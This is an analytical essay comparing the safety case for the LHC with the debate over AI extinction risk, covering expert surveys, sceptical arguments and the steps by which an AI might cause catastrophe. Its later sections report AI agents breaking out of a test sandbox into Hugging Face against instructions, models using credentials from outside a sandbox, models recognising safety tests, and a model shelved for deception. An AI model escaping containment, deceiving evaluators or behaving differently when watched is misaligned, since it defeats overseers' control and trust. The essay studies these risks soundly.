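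Searches for gravitons, the hypothetical particles that carry gravity, provide better evidence about stable black holes because their results hold whether or not black holes decay. If extra dimensions made gravity strong at the LHC's energies, some collisions should also produce gravitons. These would escape undetected, leaving a jet of particles with nothing visible to balance its momentum. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) cites searches of this kind showing that gravity does not become strong below about 3.5 TeV.

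Sokolov and Pshirkov considered only black holes with a mass of at least five times 3.5 TeV, or 17.5 TeV, which is more than the LHC can supply. Giddings and Mangano used a factor of three, which lowers the minimum to 10.5 TeV and leaves a narrow range below the LHC's collision energy of 13.6 TeV. Black holes too light for the theory to describe also remain possible, so this does not fully answer Plaga.

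### Did the furnace model hold up?

In its case against strangelets, LSAG treated the debris of a heavy-ion collision as a very hot gas. The most relevant test of this model at the LHC has come from hypernuclei, in which a particle containing a strange quark replaces a proton or neutron. Hypernuclei are the closest known relatives of strangelets, although they soon decay.

The ALICE Collaboration (2024), in *First measurement of A = 4 (anti)hypernuclei at the LHC*, counted hypernuclei made of four such particles in lead collisions from 2018. The simplest form of the model predicted too few. But these hypernuclei also have excited states, which quickly decay into the normal form and should raise the count about fourfold. A review by Aichelin, Andronic and colleagues (2026), *Light nucleus and hypernucleus production at RHIC and LHC energies*, reports that the model agrees well with the data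 when it includes those states.

Physicists already knew about the excited states and did not invent them to make the model fit. Even so, the model was wrong by a factor of about four when its list of possible states was incomplete, and nobody has a complete list for strange matter. An error of that size would hardly matter to LSAG's argument, because LSAG estimated the chance of making even an ordinary nucleus of ten particles at one in ten trillion.

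LSAG's comparison with an ice cube in a furnace fits the data less well. Light nuclei regularly come out of these collisions, even though the energy that holds one together is far smaller than the typical energy of particles in the hot debris. Physicists still disagree about how this happens. One explanation is that the nuclei form late, when protons and neutrons happen to fly off close together. Aichelin and colleagues found that physicists often cannot tell from present measurements which explanation is right. Their group includes Peter Braun-Munzinger, whose model LSAG used, as well as physicists who work on rival models.

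The disagreement matters less for safety than it might seem. *Strangelet Search in AuAu Collisions at 200 GeV*, a paper from the STAR experiment at RHIC, noted that both kinds of model predict few strangelets in the central part of the debris. In either case, the reassurance comes more from how quickly clumps become rarer as they get bigger than from the heat alone. Physicists have now checked this pattern for hypernuclei of up to four particles, and a proposed detector might extend the check to six. LSAG thought a stable strangelet would need at least ten, so its argument still depends on extrapolation, though from better data than in 2008.

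### What survival proves

John Ellis had told CERN's staff that they would see within a few weeks that LSAG was right. Seventeen years after the first collisions, the Earth's survival has ruled out some of the feared disasters but is no evidence about others.

| Feared disaster | When it would have become obvious | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Plaga's radiating black hole | Almost at once | It has not happened |
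| Rössler's fast-growing black hole | A little over five years after the first full-energy collisions | The deadline passed in 2020, counting from the first 13 TeV collisions |
| Slow-growing black hole, with five or six dimensions | After hundreds of thousands of years | Too early to tell |

A supporter of Otto Rössler could restart the countdown from when the collider reached 13.6 TeV, which would move the deadline to the second half of 2027. But Rössler's argument contains no reason to think such a small rise in energy would make the difference.

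In the slow scenario, the estimate of the shortest time a black hole would need to consume the Earth has grown since 2008. With six dimensions, this time rises with the square of the energy at which gravity becomes strong. Giddings and Mangano's figure of tens of thousands of years assumed an energy of about 1 TeV. At 3 TeV, the minimum Sokolov and Pshirkov assumed, the time is nine times as long, or about 450,000 years by their formulas. A black hole trapped in 2010 would still be far too small for anyone to notice. The argument against this scenario therefore rests on the theory that black holes decay, the survival of white dwarfs and the failure to find any sign of strong gravity at the LHC.

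Even for the fast disasters, survival is weak evidence of how small the risk was. If switching on the LHC had carried a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the Earth, people would still have survived 999,999 times out of a million. Survival makes it very unlikely that disaster was probable, but it cannot show whether the risk was one in a million or one in a trillion, which is what Adrian Kent and other critics of the safety reviews had wanted to know. The observer selection effect makes the risk of vacuum decay even harder to judge from survival.

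Nor can a safe record alone show that the upgraded machine will be safe. Suppose the collisions so far had carried a 10 per cent chance of disaster. Surviving them would not be surprising, but ten times as many collisions would carry a 65 per cent chance:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

The assurance has to come from the much longer record of collisions in nature. Even if the upgraded LHC makes ten times as many collisions as LSAG expected from the original, cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of about 10,000 such programmes on the Earth. The upgrade doesn't affect the evidence from white dwarfs, because it increases the number of collisions but keeps their energy within the 14 TeV that Giddings and Mangano studied.

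### A collider seven times as powerful

A bigger machine would need a new analysis. CERN's proposed Future Circular Collider could eventually collide protons at 100 TeV. By the same calculation as for the LHC, a cosmic-ray proton needs about fifty times as much energy to match that:

100² / (2 × 0.00094) ≈ 5 million TeV, or 5 × 10¹⁸ electronvolts

Such rays are much rarer, and the black holes they made could be harder to stop.

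Sokolov and Pshirkov, two physicists in Moscow, studied this case after a colleague raised the question at a scientific meeting. A Russian science foundation paid for the work, though they thanked Igor Tkachev, a member of LSAG, for discussions. They considered evaporation an inevitable consequence of quantum theory but assumed for the test that it does not happen.

The study uses Giddings and Mangano's account of how black holes grow, so it is only a partial check on the earlier one. It recalculated how many black holes would stay inside the Earth and found that the earlier method would have missed between 30 and 50 per cent of them, because it gave every black hole the lowest possible mass. This error made the danger look smaller, but the case for the LHC never depended on the number trapped.

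Their conclusions for the 100 TeV collider depend on the number of dimensions and on electric charge:

- With seven or more dimensions, a black hole would still grow too slowly to threaten the Earth.
- With five, it could grow faster, but only if space were warped by a finely adjusted amount. Sokolov and Pshirkov set this case aside as contrived, which is a judgement about plausibility and not an exclusion by observation.
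- With six, observation excludes stable charged black holes. If all cosmic rays at the relevant energies were protons, a white dwarf would have stopped more than 66,000 of these black holes in a billion years. One would destroy the star within 40,000 years, so the argument works even if only one ray in 66,000 is a proton.
- With six, observation excludes stable neutral black holes only if gravity becomes strong below 7.3 TeV.

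The last result does not cover the range from 7.3 TeV to about 14 TeV, above which the collider could not make black holes at all. In that range, neutral black holes made by cosmic rays could pass through even a dense white dwarf. A neutron star would stop them, but its magnetic field keeps the most energetic cosmic rays away from its surface. Sokolov and Pshirkov therefore considered black holes that cosmic rays might make in the thin gas between galaxies. Some of these black holes would later hit a neutron star. The resulting limit, at most 5.4 TeV, was weaker than the one from white dwarfs.

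Knowing exactly what cosmic rays are made of would raise the white-dwarf limit only to 7.4 TeV. Discovering a steady flow of neutrinos with energies above 100,000 TeV could help more, because they could reach the surface of a neutron star despite its magnetic field. So could discovering a population of old neutron stars near the centre of the Milky Way, where dense gas gives cosmic rays more to hit.

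By the same formulas, a neutral black hole in the gap would take at least two and a half million years to consume the Earth. But without new observations, the argument that such black holes could not threaten it would depend on the theory that they decay, as CERN's safety case for the LHC did in 2003.

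## 2023 to 2026: expert opinion and evidence on AI extinction, compared with the collider

Derek Leben called the lawsuit over the collider "almost laughable" but took fears of AI more seriously. He argued that a possible catastrophe has to pass a threshold of plausibility before anyone needs to weigh it against the benefits. He wrote that a black hole from the collider might fall below that threshold, but AI could pass it. Scientists had largely dismissed Otto Rössler's worries about the collider, whereas several research groups had put millions of dollars' worth of thought into the dangers of intelligent machines.

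Leben then set out an argument against creating AI. Any plausible chance of an infinite loss outweighs every finite benefit, the end of humanity would be an infinite loss, and AI might plausibly cause it. He found these claims credible but still concluded that people should build AI, because humanity might also die out without a superintelligence (AI that would far exceed people at nearly all intellectual work) to protect it from some other threat. He let the two infinite losses cancel, which left only AI's ordinary benefits to consider. But if the losses are finite, however large, they cancel only when they are equally likely, and Leben gave no reason to think they are.

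AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, compared the cases in late 2023. It noted that the physicists of 1999 could calculate limits on the risk from RHIC, even if they argued about what the limits meant, whereas AI researchers had no agreed method for calculating the risk of extinction.

Other writers put AI in a long line of false alarms. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, Mueller (2026) recalled that after the First World War a British prime minister expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation, and that in 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau thought a nuclear world war was coming. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* discusses fears of superintelligence alongside a list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world. The physicist Tony Rothman, writing for Project Syndicate, had already counted the collider's "black-hole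 sentinels" among the false prophets.

A list of failed prophecies proves less than it seems to, because nobody would be left to record one that came true. Many of the prophets also said disaster was certain, and their being wrong does not show there was no risk. For example, Morgenthau was wrong that nuclear war was inevitable, but it could still have happened.

The collider is a better precedent because physicists examined the particular fear that it would create a dangerous black hole and gave reasons for rejecting it. They were right, but that justifies dismissing extinction by AI only if the reasons for trusting them also apply to AI. The physicists almost all agreed, and they had evidence that did not depend on switching the collider on.

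### Who was worried

No known particle physicist called the LHC unsafe. Critics writing for the Lifeboat Foundation (2011) said that a few physicists with doctorates, some of them at Cambridge and Oxford, had voiced concern about the LHC or RHIC. Adrian Kent of Cambridge fits that description, but he criticised the safety reviews without saying that either machine was dangerous. Rainer Plaga, who claimed that a risk remained, was an astrophysicist, as was Martin Rees. Rees assured CERN in 2008 that he saw no risk but later raised the danger again in a book. Gizmodo responded by calling the theory "much-debunked".

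Nobody surveyed particle physicists, so their agreement is inferred from how few dissented. Some doubters may have kept quiet for the career reasons Johnson described, but there would have to be a great many of them for opinion about the LHC to resemble opinion about AI.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like dealing with pandemics and nuclear war. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), many of the most notable AI scientists signed it. Leaders of AI companies also signed.

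The argument became front-page news in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic working on alignment (making AI pursue the aims its developers intend), publicly backed him and added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Axios collected several estimates of the danger, which the table lists with some from other sources.

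| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | AI killing all humans within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate, formerly of Google | 10–20% | Human extinction |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Human extinction |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
| Two researchers who call themselves AI optimists | About 1% | A catastrophic takeover by AI |
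| Yann LeCun, Turing Award winner | Below 0.01% | "Doom", loosely defined |

Nanda's figure comes from The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, which quoted him calling the risk "ridiculously high". LeCun's comes from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). The highest figure on its list is 99.9 per cent, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

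These people were not all estimating the same thing, because "doom" can mean either that everyone dies or that people permanently lose control of their future. Anyone quoting such a number needs to say which. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives 46 per cent for Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, while AI Impacts puts his estimate of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent. Christiano gave no number when he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, but *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

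Concern inside the companies is not limited to a few well-known people. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI will improve faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI development. The statement does not mention extinction, so not all its signatories can be counted as believing that AI could cause it. But no comparable statement came from CERN, where John Ellis told staff that the collider's critics were "nuts".

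### What the surveys measured

Famous people and people who sign petitions may not be typical of their field. The best-known attempt to find out what ordinary AI researchers think is a survey AI Impacts ran in autumn 2023. AI Impacts emailed invitations to 20,066 addresses belonging to people who had published at six leading AI venues. Of these, 18,459 worked, and it received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 per cent.

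According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 respondents estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median estimate was 5 per cent, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 per cent. Other respondents saw slightly different versions of the question, and every version had a median of 5 or 10 per cent.

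Worried researchers may have been more willing to answer the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them assumed a "doomer" point of view.

Katja Grace, who led the survey, gave several reasons in AI Impacts' *FAQ* for doubting that this had distorted the result much. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", respondents were paid, and 95 per cent of those who began reached the last question. The median answer was also 5 per cent among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. These are good reasons, but they don't show what the other 85 per cent of researchers would have said.

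A deliberately hostile assumption gives a lower limit. Suppose that every researcher who did not respond would have put the risk at zero. About half of the 2,778 respondents put it at 5 per cent or more, so they would still make up

1,389 / 18,459 ≈ 7.5 per cent

of the researchers the survey reached. The median would fall to zero, but more than a thousand published AI researchers would remain who saw a substantial risk. Selection bias alone therefore cannot make opinion in AI look like opinion about the LHC.

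Much stronger selection of respondents does visibly affect the answers. When organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a similar question, the median answer before the event fell in the 40 to 60 per cent range.

Another reason to doubt the exact figure of 5 per cent is that few people have practice in estimating the chance of something that has never happened. Some may choose a small round number to mean "very unlikely". In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5 per cent when they answered as a percentage, but about 750,000 times lower when they answered as one chance in some number. AI researchers may be better with probabilities than other people, but Grace herself called their forecasts rough estimates. She thought they were mainly useful for disproving the assumption that nobody working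 in AI was worried.

A more recent survey, run by the Forecasting Research Institute from 19 May to 10 June 2026, used a stricter definition of disaster. The institute asked a panel of AI experts about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period would be dead by its end. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median answers under two assumptions about progress. In the slow case, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid case it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work.

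| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Almost any extinction would count as such a catastrophe, but most of these catastrophes would leave survivors, so the panel's estimates for extinction should be lower. Its members disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into acting. The published summary does not give the number of experts or a response rate, so selection bias is harder to judge than in the 2023 survey.

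In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported another survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. A researcher could want that because of concerns about jobs or cyberattacks, without expecting human extinction. Experts also disagree about whether AI poses an existential risk at all. In *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (2025), Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues each answered that question, and three of the five said no.

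Some people say experts disagree because the sceptics have not studied the problem. The survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many skilled AI researchers knew little about the main ideas in AI safety. In *Facing ai extinction* (2023), a researcher with ten years in the field attributed his colleagues' lack of concern mainly to culture and history, including earlier hype that had come to nothing. But people also choose to study AI safety because they are already worried, so the specialists are not neutral either.

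### The case for doubt

Sceptics often complain that nobody has explained how AI would kill everyone. In a 2023 Freethink article, *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*, a professor of AI wrote that many of the statement's signatories were among the field's most solid scientists but had given "no tangible scenario". He accepted that people might use AI to make weapons, but he could not see how the other dangers on the Center for AI Safety's list, such as manipulated news, would kill all eight billion people.

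Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI companies, made the same objection three years later in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He thought superintelligence would presumably exist one day. But even if it wanted to take over and nobody could unplug it, he wrote, someone would still have to explain how it would kill every human. He called the best attempt he had seen, in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, weak and unconvincing.

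The most detailed sceptical argument is in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. They observed that one species usually drives another to extinction by competing for resources, hunting or changing the environment. AI does not compete with people for resources, because people supply its electricity, chips and buildings. To do without people, it would need automated mines, factories, power stations and transport. Each step towards this would give people a chance to notice the danger and intervene. A superintelligence that depended on humanity would also have a reason to preserve it.

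That is a strong argument against sudden extinction by a machine confined to data centres. It is weaker if people automate the economy themselves for profit. A checkpoint helps only if people use it to stop, and the machine's dependence on people would protect them only while it lasted. Richards and colleagues accepted that extinction by a superintelligence was possible and wanted research on the subject to continue, but they objected to making it a global priority.

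Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) made a related objection in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published the day the statement appeared. They argued that harm from people using AI recklessly or maliciously would come sooner and was already occurring. They also argued that if the signatories really believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, company leaders should shut down their data centres. They inferred that most signatories thought the danger was some way off.

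This inference was more persuasive in 2023 than it is now. Hubinger was talking about the next decade, and he still works at Anthropic. Marcus believes that people at the companies are sincere, and he finds it terrifying that they have justified carrying on. Their conduct may be wrong or inconsistent, but it is poor evidence that they see no danger.

Richards and colleagues also compared the concern about AI to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward or punishment makes any probability of God's existence decisive. This is a fair criticism of Leben's argument, which used infinite losses. But one reply is titled *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, and that is true if the probability is substantial. A 10 per cent chance of death would worry most people even without infinite losses, so the important question is whether the 10 per cent estimate is right.

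The science writer Philip Ball thought it was "plucked out of thin air". Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, complained that no one in the media seemed curious about how Hubinger had reached his number. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, explained what was missing. Risk analysts often multiply three things:

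risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Everyone is exposed, but "AI" is too vague to be a hazard, and without a definite hazard nobody can say how vulnerable people are to it. The LHC's critics were more specific. They feared black holes with a known range of masses, so Giddings and Mangano could calculate how fast these would grow. A vague danger is harder both to establish and to refute.

### Do the warnings serve the companies?

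A warning that a product might destroy the world also advertises the product's power. Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's post for marketing, weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Marcus wrote that every such warning brings the companies billions more from investors. In 2023 Lazar and colleagues worried about regulation designed by people who want to "profit from bringing the people fire, and be trusted as the firefighters".

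Ball did not think the warnings were purely cynical. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in October 2026, he argued that the industry had set the terms of the debate and that journalists assumed the people who make AI must know best. He also reported that Hinton had left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. Coxon gave up his job too. A company would be unlikely to have its head of alignment science announce, as advertising, that it had no plan for controlling its future products.

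People's interests were easier to interpret in the collider debate than they are in the AI debate. CERN's physicists wanted to run the machine and said it was safe, so a cautious listener had reason to trust them a little less. AI researchers who call their own work dangerous are partly speaking against their interests, although investors may reward them for it. Sceptics have interests as well. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the 2023 essay, is a vice president at Google. Knowing these interests helps a listener decide how far to trust each speaker, but it does not settle whether AI could kill everyone.

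### Looking for AI's cosmic rays

CERN's *Safety of the LHC* says that whatever the collider will do, "Nature has already done many times over". Cosmic rays therefore gave physicists a natural control for the experiment.

AI has no such control. As AI Impacts pointed out, no human has ever dealt with an intelligence more capable than all humans. Humanity's long survival is therefore no evidence about the risk from a kind of machine that has never existed. Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age to estimate an upper limit on the risk from colliders, but they excluded dangers that only new technology makes possible.

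People sometimes use evolution as evidence instead, since humans have wiped out many less intelligent species. Richards and colleagues replied that most extinctions did not depend on intelligence. When plants spread in the Late Devonian period, they changed the atmosphere and may have helped to kill three-quarters of all species, including many that were more intelligent than plants. This weakens the analogy, but it does not mean that a superintelligence would be safe. The example also shows that a species can destroy others without intending to.

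Huge numbers of people use existing AI systems, which have not caused human extinction. Judging more capable systems by that record is like judging the LHC only by the safe operation of weaker accelerators. CERN's physicists also had evidence from cosmic rays with energies above the LHC's. AI developers have no equivalent evidence, because their experience is only with systems less capable than the ones people fear.

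Physicists also had a well-tested theory for extrapolating from one energy to the next. They disagreed about Hawking's derivation but could agree on how to calculate a black hole's path through a star. *But experts don't all agree about the risks*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, notes that two of the three scientists who shared a Turing Award for founding modern AI warn of its dangers, while the third, LeCun, dismisses them. It calls this a sign of an immature science. In most fields immaturity is reassuring, because people cannot build powerful machines before they understand the principles, but AI developers have built powerful systems without that understanding.

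The lack of a natural control for AI removes a source of reassurance, but it isn't evidence that AI is dangerous. The same was true of the gaps Kent found in the limits on strangelets. Judging whether AI is dangerous requires examining the argument that it is.

### From a clever machine to extinction

The usual argument that an uncontrolled AI could cause human extinction has about five steps. One, which Leben took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is that there are so many possible values that those of a very powerful AI would probably conflict with humanity's sooner or later. The table separates what people had observed by December 2026 from what they were still guessing.

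| Step | Observed | Still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers build a superintelligence | AI exceeds people at many tasks, and leading companies believe they are close to automating AI research | Progress continues until AI is far better than people at nearly everything |
| 2. It pursues aims nobody intended | AI agents have broken into outside computer systems | A more capable system has lasting aims that conflict with human survival |
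| 3. People cannot stop it | Operators have failed to notice misbehaviour in time | A system can defeat a determined effort to shut it down |
| 4. It no longer needs people | Nothing close to this, since people still supply its power, chips and repairs | Machines run the whole supply chain, or AI controls weapons that could kill everyone |
| 5. It causes the death of every human | Nothing | It has both a reason and a way to leave no survivors |

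There is less evidence for the later steps, which are the ones that Marcus, and Richards and colleagues, criticise. Extinction requires every step to happen, just as a strangelet disaster required all four of the Brookhaven committee's conditions. But the committee could assess each condition using measurements and a theory, whereas people assign probabilities to the later steps for AI mainly by judgement.

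Small differences in judgement then become very large ones. Suppose someone gives each step the same probability, assuming the earlier ones have happened:

0.9⁵ ≈ 59 per cent

0.5⁵ ≈ 3 per cent

0.1⁵ = 1 in 100,000

This partly explains how informed people can reach estimates as far apart as Yampolskiy's and LeCun's. It also shows why the steps need conditional probabilities. A machine able to defeat every attempt to stop it would probably also be good at acquiring factories, so treating the steps as independent gives an answer that is too low.

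At least one route to extinction has fewer steps. A person could use AI to design a biological weapon, which would not require the AI to have unintended aims or escape control. Axios listed this among the researchers' fears. Extinction would still be difficult to cause this way, because a weapon that killed most people might leave some alive.

### What misbehaving agents show

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to test them in a sealed environment, and they acted against its engineers' instructions. The company commissioned an independent report that, according to Ball, described some agents as "coordinators" and "recruiters". Hendrix (2026) noted in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* that agents from Anthropic and Meta had also intruded on other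 organisations' systems in the preceding months.

When CNN asked Coxon how AI might cause extinction, he pointed to the OpenAI incident. Ball thought the interviewer should have replied, "so that's it?" Ball cited the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who said that OpenAI had turned off safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the agents a route to the internet. She said its staff could have switched the agents off at any time if they had been paying attention, and concluded that OpenAI had lacked proper security measures. Ball also objected that saying the AI had "gone rogue" hides who was responsible.

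Mitchell's account is a good reason not to treat the episode as a preview of extinction. It is less reassuring about the third step, because a machine that attentive operators could stop might still cause extinction if its operators were inattentive. The incident is direct evidence that AI agents can work together to pursue a goal in ways their developers did not want, but it provides no evidence that the agents wanted to harm people, could survive without humans or could have killed anyone.

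Safety tests have a different problem, because AI models sometimes say during a test that they may be in one. If a model can recognise a test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. This does not show that the model would behave worse outside tests, but it makes its safety harder to establish. Physicists assessing the collider did not have this difficulty, because protons behave the same way whether or not they are part of a safety study.

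Further incidents could strengthen the evidence for the second and third steps while adding little for the last two. A year without incidents would not rule out danger from a much more capable system.

### The formula applied to both cases

Ord and colleagues' formula adds the risk that remains if a safety argument is wrong. For the LHC, that argument is CERN's safety case. AI has no equivalent, so the closest substitute is the sceptics' argument that extinction is practically impossible. The numbers below are invented to show how the formula works.

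| Case | Risk if the argument is sound | Chance that it is unsound | Risk if it is unsound | Total risk | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LHC | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | About 1 in a billion | 8 |
| AI, giving weight to the warnings | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | About 1 in 100 | 80 million |
| AI, with more sceptical figures | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in a million | 8,000 |

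In the second row, a person who is 90 per cent sure that the sceptics are right still gets a total risk of 1 per cent. To match the LHC's one in a billion, with the risk still 1 in 10 if the sceptics are wrong, that person would have to put the chance that they are wrong at about 1 in 100 million. Few arguments about the future of technology justify that much confidence.

In the LHC row, the risk if the argument is unsound is set low because most mistakes in CERN's case would leave the rest of it intact. A sceptic can say the same about AI. If Richards and colleagues were wrong about automation, for example, an AI would still need a reason to kill everyone. That is a good argument for using a figure below 1 in 10. How far below depends on the disputed steps, and there is no theory or natural record to check them against.

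The formula also reduces very high estimates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Yudkowsky at above 95 per cent. Suppose his argument implies 95 per cent, has a 30 per cent chance of being unsound, and leaves a 1 per cent risk if it is:

0.95 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 0.3 ≈ 67 per cent

Anyone who claims near-certainty about extinction needs as much confidence in a long argument as someone who claims near-certainty about safety.

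### Which experts to follow

Someone who deferred to the experts in 2008 could ignore the fear that the collider would create a dangerous black hole. Deferring to AI researchers in 2026 means accepting that they are divided and that many serious people among them see a risk of extinction of several per cent. Even allowing for poor surveys and rounded numbers, this is a reason to investigate the danger. It would be odd to overrule this divided opinion because physicists agreed that a collider was safe.

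Sceptics can answer that AI researchers are experts in only part of the problem. Physicists and astronomers can judge whether a black hole would consume the Earth, but whether AI could kill everyone also depends on weapons, epidemics, industry and how governments respond. Marcus doubts that people at AI companies know much about these subjects. Ball criticised Hinton's claims about consciousness on the same grounds, saying they leave cognitive scientists in despair.

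This objection means the 5 or 10 per cent figures deserve less weight, but it does not show that experts agree the risk is negligible. If nobody has the right expertise, nobody can give the kind of assurance that CERN gave about the LHC.

The disagreement also matters because people who have named an acceptable risk of extinction have usually chosen a very small one. AI Impacts found that Arthur Compton, a leader of the atomic bomb project, reportedly would have stopped work if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been above about three in a million, at a time when he feared a Nazi victory. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested that his limit for AI "might be as high as" 2 per cent if it would answer humanity's greatest questions. A 2 per cent risk is equivalent to about 160 million expected deaths. The risk in the more sceptical row of the table is within Compton's limit,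 while the risk in the row that gives weight to the warnings is more than 3,000 times that limit. Both risks, and the illustrative figure for the LHC, are far above Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year.

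## 2025 to 2026: who reviews and who decides on AI, compared with the collider

Compton, Aaronson and Kent each proposed a limit on the risk people should accept. The Statement on Superintelligence, which a campaigning nonprofit released in October 2025, would leave that judgement to scientists and the public. The full text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence and sets two conditions for lifting it:

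- "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"
- "strong public buy-in"

Tens of thousands of people signed the statement, including AI researchers and other public figures. It does not define "broad consensus" or explain how to measure buy-in.

Almost all particle physicists agreed that the LHC was safe by the time it started, so it met the scientific condition. But the statement would ban development as well as use, so an equivalent rule for colliders would have required agreement before construction. CERN's Council voted to build the LHC in 1994, seven years before theorists predicted that it might make black holes. Physicists would probably have agreed in 1994 that it was safe, but nobody had yet examined the danger that later alarmed the public.

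Member governments approved the collider through their delegates, but no country held a public vote on it. CERN tried to reassure people in 2008 but never asked for their permission. Nobody knows whether they would have given it, because the poll John Ellis mentioned may have been unscientific.

AI currently meets neither condition. Researchers have no consensus about the danger, and polls show that most Americans are uneasy about the technology.

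### Checking an argument and checking a model

CERN chose its own reviewers, and independent ones would have been hard to find. Johnson notes that nearly 9,000 physicists took part in its experiments, and that CERN boasted of attracting half the world's particle physicists. The reviewers partly made up for this by publishing their full argument, including the equations, the masses of the stars and their assumptions about cosmic rays. Rainer Plaga could therefore look for gaps without needing anything more from CERN. The argument also covered every proton collision up to 14 TeV, so CERN did not need a new argument each time it raised the energy.

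AI companies usually publish a system card with a major new model, reporting what the model can do and how it behaved in safety tests. In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as low. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) describes tests in which Anthropic put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to contain it. The model used login credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5 and 3.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5.

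This is a great improvement on Mythos 5, but it is hard to say what it implies about the risk of a catastrophe. Breaking out in 3 per cent of tests is not the same as having a 3 per cent chance of doing something terrible, and no established theory converts one figure into the other. Giddings and Mangano could calculate how long a black hole would take to consume the Earth, but estimating the risk of an AI disaster from test results requires much more judgement.

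Mythos 5.2 may also behave differently outside tests. Anthropic said the model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which made its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026), a government body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96 per cent of cases a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This was a useful outside check on the company's own tests.

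Ellis called CERN's reviews "a foregone conclusion", but an AI company's review can end in a decision not to release a model. OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, November 2026). A company loses something by giving up a planned release, so the decision is evidence that OpenAI takes its tests seriously. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, and outsiders have little basis for judging whether the standard was high enough.

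Reviewing a model just before its release may also be too late. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running on experimental models that OpenAI had not released. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while it trains and experiments with models. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. CERN could finish its safety argument before the first collision because the argument relied on stars and cosmic rays. An AI developer must build and run a model to test it, so the testing can itself be dangerous.

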